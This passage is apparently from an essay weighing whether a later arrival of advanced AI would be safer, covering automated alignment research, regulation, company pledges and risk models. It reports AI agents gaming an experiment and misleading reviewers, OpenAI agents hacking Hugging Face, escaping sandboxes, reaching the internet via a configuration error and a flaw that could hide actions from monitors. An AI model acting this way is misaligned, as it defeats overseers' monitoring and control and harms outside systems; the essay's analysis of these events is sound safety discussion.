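Much alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) considers a chain in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. It acknowledges that the AI might sabotage the research, or might fail to find a solution and everyone would know. Its main concern is that an honest AI could produce convincing work containing serious mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then go ahead, believing they had succeeded. Extra months would reduce this danger only if people spent them checking the work, and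 10,000 AI researchers could produce far more than anyone could check.

Even in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where success was easy to measure, some agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, but in a few it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a flagged attempt. The 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

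Earlier human work would still matter if AI did most of the research, because the AI would build on it. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, nearly all the AI agents' methods for making a model stand by the truth used an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. Without the survey of existing research, the agents achieved 20.7 percent of the possible improvement on that failure instead of 29.4 percent, although this was a single run. Every test in the experiment also depended on people having first noticed a problem. A delay before automation could therefore be valuable if researchers used it to find more failures and build good tests for them.

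Some research has to be done in sequence, even when it is automated. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* outlines cases in which limits on parallel work slow or prevent an explosion of automated research. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a thousand copies of an AI will have to wait for that result, just as a thousand people would. AI might still get through the sequence faster by becoming better at choosing experiments, and Epoch AI thinks AI could improve at this much more quickly than people can.

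Experiments take time no matter who designs them. In Chen and colleagues' study, each agent tried about 30 methods in two days because training took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when AI works on its own for days. If a single test took four days, 30 tests in a row would take four months. More computers would allow more tests at once, but a test whose design depended on the previous result would still have to wait for it. If tests took that long, a delay of a few months in AI's arrival could determine whether researchers finished them.

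### Is safety research catching up?

If AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, everything safety researchers learn before then helps, even if their work advances no faster than AI does. But if each generation of AI brings new kinds of failure, researchers will have to keep solving new problems, and their speed relative to the rest of the field will matter a good deal.

Safety research seems to be falling behind in staff numbers. One rough guess is that the number of people making AI more capable grows by 30 to 40 percent a year, compared with 21 percent for technical safety. If capability staff grew by 35 percent a year, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher would halve about every six years. One wouldn't expect this if the extra years were steadily making AI safer, but it doesn't settle the question, because some safety problems may need only a few good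 people.

In another, more encouraging experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures together in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. That solution used only about 2,400 training examples, while published methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands.

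If weaker AI can reliably align stronger AI, safety could keep up even when progress is very fast. But Sonnet 5 was barely weaker than the early Opus 4.8 it was training, scoring 156 on Epoch AI's capabilities index against 158. The early Opus 4.8 had also already had some alignment training, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The result is also not evidence about failures outside the ten.

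Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because it is easier to tell whether an AI has become more capable than whether it has become safer. Automated researchers can work on either alignment or capability. METR's estimate that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic was about progress on capability benchmarks. A company that assigned 1,000 of its 10,000 AI researchers to safety and the rest to building a more powerful model would get more safety research done in a year than people do now, but it might also have a far more dangerous model to make safe.

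## Do governments and companies use the extra time?

Governments and AI companies have made some use of the years since 2023. Legislators have passed rules, though most require companies to disclose their practices rather than change them. Companies made some of their most expensive changes in the summer of 2026, within weeks of a serious accident.

### Laws passed and laws put off

The European Union has gone furthest. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators wrote most of the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Companies have had to follow those rules since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand information, test models itself and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Developers of the most capable models must also assess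 and work to reduce the large-scale risks their models pose.

The EU took more than five years to turn a proposal into enforceable powers. The Commission could have done little about dangerous AI if it had arrived in 2025, so Europe is better prepared for a later arrival than it was for an early one. It is hard to say how much better, because the Commission has held these powers for only a few months.

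The EU has also delayed some of its AI requirements. Companies that make "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were supposed to meet new requirements in August 2026. Makers of regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices, had until August 2027. In July 2026 the EU moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

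The postponement itself probably matters little for the risk of catastrophe, because the postponed duties deal mainly with problems like discrimination and unsafe products. The reason for it is more worrying, because legislators gave everyone another 12 to 16 months after the people writing the standards fell behind. If deadlines move whenever preparations are late, people may be no better prepared for AGI if it arrives later.

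The United States has no binding federal law on the safety of the most powerful models, so the states have acted first. California's governor vetoed a strong bill in 2024, then signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. It has similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a company to get permission before it trains a dangerous model. Illinois has followed with its own safety law, SB 315.

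Congress and the White House have spent much of their effort on whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach a ban to a defence bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws they considered onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

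In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a federal AI bill. Companies with revenue above $500 million that train the most powerful models would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, $300 million over three years. According to *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), a spending package that Congress was considering that January allowed the center up to $10 million.

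But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's audit and transparency requirements would end after three years unless Congress renewed them, as would its freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, the requirements would have lapsed at the end of 2029, before the AGI dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in January 2026. Congress would have had to renew the law when it might be needed most, perhaps after three uneventful years.

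Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into eleven bills to get it through the House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The most important of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, contains the safety rules for powerful models. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

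Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers but will still need to reach agreement with a Republican president or override his veto.

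The White House can act much faster without Congress. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government review advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The same month his administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had rescinded the controls by the end of the month. So the government may need only days or weeks to impose precautions in an emergency, but it can remove them just as quickly. President Biden's earlier order requiring developers to report their largest training runs lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it in January 2025.

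### Promises to pause

Companies can take precautions without waiting for a law, and several promised to. In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional pledge. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, because stopping alone might let less careful companies get ahead.

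This is a reasonable worry, but a company that promises to pause only when it is well ahead will hardly ever have to pause in a race as close as the one Lifland and Kokotajlo found.

Anthropic's public pledge not to press on without safeguards lasted about two years and five months. If dangerous AI had arrived in 2025, pressing on would at least have broken that pledge. Dangerous AI did not arrive by then, and the company is now bound by a weaker commitment, so in this case the extra time made people less prepared.

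OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge how dangerous a model is and what protection it needs, in April 2025. The revised policy lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm.

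Under policies like these, each company's caution depends on the least cautious company in the race. Companies could use a delay to become more careful, but a longer race also leaves more time for any one of them to give the others an excuse to be less careful.

### After Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI changed more in the next six weeks than its written policies had led it to change before. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

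OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new precautions. The company used to monitor only the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

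Little of this depended on having been attacked first. OpenAI could have extended its monitoring a year earlier. It had the money but lacked a strong enough reason. Its later reasons included the accident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own framework. But the company had known for years that such models were coming.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring, one of these safeguards, adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A competitor that skipped monitoring could therefore run its models about 20 percent more on the same hardware. In a close race, that is a considerable temptation, and it will persist as memory of the accident fades.

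The precautions have stayed in place so far, but they were not enough. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. The company had built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether the model would exceed its instructions when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But in September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet.

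OpenAI paused training again, this time for 11 days. It set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and some of the agents escaped their sandboxes, the sealed environments they were supposed to work in, and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access during training and resumed on 1 October.

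Outsiders have only partly checked these repairs. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it relied on. The two groups had not verified this when they published their findings in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

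OpenAI also dropped plans to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that internal tests had found problems with the model's safety and alignment, and with how it handled tasks without authorisation. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay rather than a permanent cancellation. If the reports are right, this is the most encouraging of OpenAI's decisions, because the company acted on test results before the model could do damage outside the company.

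The two training pauses lasted a total of 25 days, which is too short for much safety research. They are valuable mostly because of what OpenAI built during them and has kept since.

A later arrival should allow more accidents like this to happen first. Suppose frightening but survivable AI accidents happen at random, once every two years on average. The chance of at least one such warning before dangerous AI arrives is about 63 percent if the arrival is two years away, and over 99 percent if it is ten years away. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of delay, because the rate of accidents probably depends on how capable AI is. If AI stayed too weak to do much harm until shortly before it became dangerous, a long wait would not bring many more warnings than a short one.

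People also learn mainly about the dangers they have seen. OpenAI improved its security and monitoring after its agents broke into other computers. But an AI that made honest mistakes in safety research, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, might not cause an accident until it was too late. A company could become much better at keeping AI inside a sandbox without learning whether the AI was safe to release.

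### When nothing happens

If accidents make people more careful, a predicted date that passes without incident might make them less careful. Someone who heard that AGI would come in 2027 may pay less attention to warnings in 2028 if it hasn't arrived. The best evidence on this "cry-wolf effect" comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, controlling for other differences between the tornadoes. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical difference between an area and the average), expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher.

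This effect is large, but Simmons and Sutter had data on casualties, not on how people responded to warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) collected some of the missing data for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* by interviewing people within a month of a warning. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or any other protective action.

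Most residents had not noticed the false alarms. About 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. The actual rate in a county did not predict its residents' estimates. False alarms seem unlikely to make people complacent if they don't know about them, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result. Trainor and colleagues advised significant caution.

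A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to their counties' warning records. The actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods had mostly found no cry-wolf effect either.

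The tornado research gives some reason to expect that missed dates will weaken the response to AI warnings, but not that they will end it. Even Simmons and Sutter's highest estimate is consistent with most people still responding. A missed date for AGI is also only one false alarm, while residents of some counties in Lim and colleagues' study had lived through five years in which every warning was false.

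But a missed date could do more damage with AI than with tornadoes. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes and protects the person who does it, whereas a company that stops training a model may lose billions of dollars while most of the benefit goes to other people. Unlike someone who hears a siren, its executives therefore have a strong motive to treat a missed date as proof that the warning was wrong.

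Research on other hazards suggests that cheap precautions are the most likely to survive a long wait. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* argues that cheap preparations are justified at a higher rate of false alarms than expensive ones. A rule that companies must report accidents costs little even if AGI comes ten years late, so legislators have little reason to repeal it. Monitoring that takes a fifth more computing power is harder to defend over the same delay.

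The way a forecast is presented also affects whether people heed it. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a study of volcanoes, people are most likely to stop complying with warnings when they mistake them for yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It suggests describing an alert as a period of higher risk. *AI 2027* did roughly this by publishing probabilities, but its title also named a year, and newspapers remembered the year.

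After GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, several well-known forecasters moved their dates later, and White House advisers said the fears of imminent AGI had been wrong. This was a small test of whether missed dates make people complacent. If they do, we would expect governments and companies to have taken fewer precautions in the following months.

During the extra time, the governors of California and New York signed AI laws, but Trump issued an order against state laws and Anthropic retreated from its pledge. Trump's administration cited competition with China, and Anthropic cited competition with other companies, so their stated reasons had little to do with when AI was expected to arrive. Competition seems to have been a bigger obstacle to precautions than complacency.

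In one exit poll in November 2026, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were worried about electricity bills and their neighbourhoods. Their concern may produce laws that do nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### A known date and an unknown one

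The year 2000 computer problem shows what people can do when they know the date of a problem in advance. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971. Most organisations did nothing for another 25 years, and in early 1997 the US government still expected to spend only $2.3 billion on its own systems. It eventually spent more than $8 billion. The Commerce Department estimated the cost to the whole country at about $100 billion.

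People were late to fix the Year 2000 computer bug, but few important systems failed. Many then decided that the danger had been exaggerated. They may have been partly right, because countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. But the countries that spent heavily would have had few failures even if all of that spending had been necessary. Anyone who prepares well for AI will have the same problem, because people can easily mistake a prevented disaster for a false alarm.

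SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003, killed 774 and then disappeared. The outbreak was a warning that another dangerous coronavirus could emerge, though nobody knew when. Researchers began developing vaccines, but funders lost interest once there were no more patients. By 2016 a team in Houston led by Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi had manufactured a SARS vaccine but could not get money to test it in people. After Covid-19 appeared at the end of 2019, the US government committed roughly $18 billion to vaccines and treatments within a year.

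The Houston vaccine might not have worked well against a different coronavirus, but human trials would have taught researchers something about how to make one that did. Researchers did use some of the time. After an outbreak of MERS in 2012 revived some of the research, scientists worked out how to stabilise the protein that coronavirus vaccines target. Partly because of this, Moderna could begin testing a Covid-19 vaccine in people about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

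As with the coronavirus, nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, which makes it easier to neglect. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year. The chance that it arrives during a four-year presidency is about 19 percent, so a president who spends heavily on preparation will probably leave office with no visible danger to justify the expense. Five presidents in a row could each leave the problem to the next, but the chance that dangerous AI arrives during those twenty years is about 64 percent.

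An uncertain date should make people start sooner only if they plan years ahead and expect to be in charge when the danger comes, and elected politicians often can't do either. For people who can, no delay is safe if the danger might come next year. By contrast, everyone knew in 1971 that they had 29 years to fix their computers before 2000, which is partly why they waited.

Unlike SARS, AI has not gone away, which helps keep attention on its risks. Companies release new models every few months, and Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members of the House have joined a new caucus that plans to investigate AI malfunctions. Attention is more likely to fade if AI stops improving for several years. AGI would then be very late, but governments and companies would have few reminders of why they should keep paying for precautions.

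## What can become more dangerous while the world waits?

While the world waits for advanced AI, chips get cheaper, more companies and countries learn to build it, and developers may switch to methods that are harder to control. Any of these changes could make AI more dangerous when it arrives, even if safety research and regulation keep improving. A longer wait also leaves more time for nuclear wars and engineered pandemics, which add to the total risk of catastrophe even if AI gets no more dangerous.

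### Cheap chips and a late discovery

A compute overhang is a stock of hardware so large that a new algorithm can run at enormous scale as soon as somebody finds it. One could arise if AGI requires a new idea, not just more computing power, and chip makers keep improving their chips for other uses in the meantime. When a researcher finds the idea, the chips to run it would be cheap and plentiful, and the world would soon have a huge number of AGIs instead of a few slow and expensive ones.

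Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grew by about 49 percent a year, after inflation, between early 2023 and late 2025. If that growth continued for ten years, a dollar would buy about 54 times as much (1.49<sup>10</sup>). A company that could have run 1,000 copies of an AGI at the start could then run about 54,000 for the same money. If the copies did AI research, takeoff would probably be faster, though not 54 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

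The multiple depends heavily on the trend assumed. In Epoch AI's older data, the performance of graphics chips per dollar doubled only every 2.46 years, which gives a factor of about 17 over a decade. Such figures cover the price of buying chips but, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes, leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure, so the cost of running the copies might fall by less. Better software would make it fall by more.

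A large overhang forms only if AI is late because of a missing idea. If it is late because companies lack computing power, they will probably build it soon after they have just enough. They could still run many copies, since training a model takes far more computing power than running one, but they wouldn't have 54 times more computing power than they needed.

Heavy spending on chips also leaves AI developers less room to expand suddenly. A university group that uses a ten-thousandth of the world's AI chips could in principle expand 10,000-fold after a breakthrough. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already used so much of the world's AI computing power in 2025 that together they could expand only three- to fivefold before chip makers had to produce more. Companies with that much hardware can also test new ideas at large scale soon after they arise, which makes one sudden jump less likely. But if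 the missing idea needs much less computing power than today's language models do, the data centres that companies are building now will be the overhang that makes a sudden jump possible.

Extra hardware can also make AI safer if companies use it for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab whose computing power doubles every six months, and which normally spends half of it on making its models more capable. If the lab stops this work for a year, it will have four times as much computing power when it resumes. It could then match the pace it would have had a year earlier with only an eighth of its computing power. This would free three-eighths for safety, which is one and a half times all the computing power the lab had before the wait. But if the lab went back to using half for capabilities, it would advance twice as fast in Gan's scenario,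 and a company in a close race would be tempted to do that.

### More companies and countries

Cheaper chips also let more people build advanced AI. If chips keep getting cheaper at the rate Epoch AI currently estimates, a project that needs $10 billion of chips today would need about $185 million worth in ten years, which hundreds of companies could afford. Stephen McAleese, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that some of the newcomers could not afford a safety team, that many small labs would be harder for inspectors to watch than a few big ones, and that the race would probably get worse. In his worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build a superintelligence.

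Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. The best Chinese models, many of them open, seem to be only months behind the best American ones. If open models stay that close, many people will have dangerous AI within a year or so of its first appearance, whether that happens in 2030 or 2045. A delay therefore adds little to this danger and has more effect on who builds dangerous AI first.

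Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) expects an American company to be first if AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, but puts China and the United States about level if that happens around 2045. The United States currently controls the supply of advanced chips, and a long wait would give China time to develop its own. A later takeoff might also depend more on building chip factories quickly, which China may be better at. Forethought worries mainly that authoritarian governments would have more say over the future. The risk of losing control of AI depends more on whether a strong rival makes both sides hurry.

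A leader in AI can be careful only until a rival catches up. Gan treats the lead as a time limit and takes the figures from the AI Futures Project, which puts the leading country four to eight months ahead and estimates that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Among the top American companies, the lead is about two months at most. A government that slowed all its companies at once could therefore be much more careful than any one company acting alone. If China caught up during a long wait, the US would lose that extra time, and without an agreement, either country would risk falling behind if it slowed down.

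Further competitors may not add much haste, because going from no rivals to one probably matters much more than going from five to ten, and the leading American companies already have several close rivals. But more competitors would make an agreement harder to reach, as would worse relations between governments. McAleese points out that a war between great powers could make AI more dangerous even if it didn't kill everyone. It could end cooperation on safety and push both sides to develop AI recklessly.

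A long wait could also weaken the links between safety researchers and the companies that build AI. Many researchers now work at or with the leading companies. Forethought expects them to lose influence if new companies overtake the current leaders, if governments take over the work, or if the lead moves to China. But it weakly expects the spread of AI before takeoff to do more good than harm. AI might help more people make bioweapons, but it might also strengthen defences against them and help governments make better decisions.

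### A different kind of AI

Today's leading AI systems first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which Forethought suggests may make them unusually safe. The writing gives them a detailed understanding of what people value, and developers can then train them to act on that understanding. An AI that learned everything by winning strategy games such as StarCraft would have had little chance to learn about human values, and developers might have a much harder time teaching it those values.

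If AI comes soon, it will probably be a descendant of today's language models. If it comes late, one likely reason is that language models reached a limit and another method replaced them. Suppose the risk of catastrophe once AI arrives is 8 percent if it descends from language models, which learn from human text, and 16 percent if it uses the replacement method. If the chance that AI descends from language models is 90 percent for arrival in 2030 and 30 percent for arrival in 2040, the average risk rises from 8.8 percent in 2030 to 13.6 percent in 2040.

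Safety research would have to cut the risk by more than a third during those ten years to make up for the change. If research lowers the risk as it did in the earlier example, where the field grew by 25 percent a year, ten years of research would remove only 29 percent. It would remove less if some of what researchers learned from language models didn't apply to the new systems.

There are good reasons to doubt that the current method is so safe. An AI can understand what people value without caring about it, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face even though models of this kind learn from human writing. Developers also increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which doesn't teach models to imitate human text, so the method could become more dangerous even if AI arrives on schedule. A replacement might be safer, as Russell hopes when he asks researchers to rebuild AI on other foundations.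 Forethought calls the change of method the most convincing reason to think that an AI takeover is less likely if AI comes soon, but still expects later arrival to be safer overall.

### The price of waiting

McAleese also tried to work out whether the other dangers of waiting outweigh the benefits. He first estimated the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022, when he was writing, would cause an existential catastrophe. He thought the risk might be 90 percent or higher with no alignment work at all, while Ord's estimate of 10 percent for this century assumes that people will put serious effort into safety. McAleese chose 50 percent, between the two. He then guessed that each further year of alignment work would lower the risk by about one percentage point, bringing it close to zero after around 50 years.

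He compared this with Ord's estimates, from *The Precipice*, of the chance that other dangers cause an existential catastrophe. The last column shows each estimate spread evenly over the century.

| Danger | Chance per century | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| All natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
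| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.03% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 0.03% |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 0.02% |

Natural disasters, natural pandemics, nuclear war and environmental damage together pose a risk of about 0.003 percent a year. On McAleese's figures, a year's delay would lower the risk from AI by about 300 times as much as it added in these other risks. Over a thousand years, the other risks would still total less than 4 percent. Waiting would be safer even if a year of alignment work lowered AI risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so the result is not very sensitive to his guess about how much that work helps.

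New technologies are a better reason for haste. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and the other human-made dangers total about 8 percent this century, nearly as much as his estimate for AI. Superintelligence could help people get through these dangers if it came first and went well, but if it came last, people would have to survive them all without its help and then face the risk from AI as well.

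A risk of 8 percent a century, spread evenly, is about 0.08 percentage points a year, roughly a twelfth of the reduction in risk that McAleese expects from a year of alignment work. By his figures, waiting is still safer, but the accuracy of the 8 percent estimate now matters a great deal. He defends it by saying that these risks differ so much in size that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough. That is a fair defence when the gap is 300-fold, but a tenfold error would nearly close a twelvefold gap. The risk may also be spread unevenly. If engineered pathogens become cheap to make in the 2030s, most of the century's risk from them could fall within the wait for AI. McAleese concludes that hurrying might lower the total risk if the danger from other technologies is greater than that from AI, or is growing.

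Forethought also expects the years before superintelligence to be unusually dangerous. Weaker AI could help people make pathogens before anyone has AI good enough to stop them, and great powers might fight over who gets superintelligence first. Two of its researchers guessed that moving AI's arrival from 2027 to 2045 would add two or three percentage points to the loss from catastrophes other than an AI takeover. That is between 0.1 and 0.2 points a year, somewhat more than Ord's figures suggest, though the researchers had little confidence in their numbers.

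Waiting also becomes less worthwhile as AI gets safer, because there is less risk left to remove. Suppose each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk, and other dangers add 0.1 percent a year. Starting from McAleese's 50 percent AI risk, waiting would reduce the total risk for about 37 years, until the AI risk was down to about 1 percent. But a government might believe there is a 1 percent chance each year that an enemy will destroy it. If it cared only about its own survival, it would stop waiting when the AI risk was still about 9 percent, a much larger risk than the rest of the world would want to take.

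McAleese assumes that AI is harmless until somebody builds a superintelligence. Gan also counts the danger from models already in use, and separates it from the danger of training stronger ones. Taking longer to reach a given capability gives existing models more months to cause a catastrophe, and does not by itself make training the next one safer. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk from each leading company at about 1 percent a month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create about an 11 percent risk of catastrophe, more than 3,000 times the yearly risk from nuclear war, environmental damage and natural dangers.

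A delay therefore adds fairly little risk if it comes before such models exist, but could add a lot if it comes after. Unfortunately, safety researchers can probably learn most from studying nearly dangerous systems. A company can avoid some of the added risk by switching off its most dangerous models during the delay, or by letting only safety researchers use them.

### Speeding up everything

The most general argument for speed is about technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. In their simplest model, each level of technology, *A*, has its own yearly danger, δ(*A*). Then:

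total danger *X* = Σ δ(*A*) × (years spent at level *A*), summed over all levels

chance of survival = e<sup>−*X*</sup>

Suppose the world has to pass through a stage in which the risk of catastrophe is 0.2 percent a year. If this takes 50 years, *X* is 0.1 and the total risk is about 9.5 percent. If people develop technology twice as fast, they get through in 25 years and the total risk falls to about 4.9 percent.

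Faster progress lowers the risk only if technology eventually makes the world safe. If the yearly danger never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping progress would also make it certain, because people would face the same danger every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. People might be safer at first, but they would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one standoff would end in catastrophe.

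Growing wealth is a reason to expect the danger to fall eventually. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly danger would then rise at first and later decline. In one simulation, it is 0.1 percent today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of survival. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

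McAleese would expect a ten-year delay to AI to lower its risk by ten percentage points. The two results are compatible because Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider speeding up every technology, including those that make people safer, whereas McAleese considers delaying AI while alignment research continues. A world in which only AI arrives late is closer to McAleese's case.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example in which faster technological growth can be fatal. The yearly danger is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that improves only as years pass, however fast technology advances. Humanity has a chance if technology grows slowly enough for the danger to fade, but catastrophe is certain if technology grows too fast for safety to catch up. Soares's 25-year alignment projects would behave like this safety factor, because speeding up everything else wouldn't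 finish them sooner.

The forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argues that the case for hurrying may not hold if AGI is a very high peak of danger still ahead. In the simplest model, a higher peak is a stronger reason to hurry, because each year spent there is more dangerous. The objection succeeds if people can lower the peak before they reach it, for example by spending more on safety without growing any faster. The post suggests that most people worried about existential risk are trying to do this.

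The result also changes if the danger comes from developing a technology instead of living with it. In January 2025 conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of this transition risk. They suppose the yearly danger is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly danger by 2<sup>ζ</sup> but halves the number of years, so it multiplies the total danger by 2<sup>ζ−1</sup>.

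| ζ | Total danger at twice the speed | Total danger at half the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% lower | 41% higher |
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 41% higher | 29% lower |

When ζ is 1, the total danger is the same however fast progress goes, just as six pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette are as dangerous in a minute as in a year. For AI, ζ could well be above 1, because developers who go faster have less time to learn from each model before they train the next. If so, slowing down would lower the total danger.

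Safety spending can reverse this again, but only once people are rich enough for it to be worthwhile. From then on, if they always spend the best amount, a brief speed-up lowers the total danger as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). Here β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces the danger, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, so the threshold becomes 5. Until people are that rich, the best amount to spend in the model is zero and the threshold stays at 1. In the simulation, that point is about 25 years away. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their formula overstates the effect of safety spending, because it treats one safety measure as covering any number of experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works that way, but every laboratory needs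 its own safety equipment, and each new AI model may need its own alignment work.

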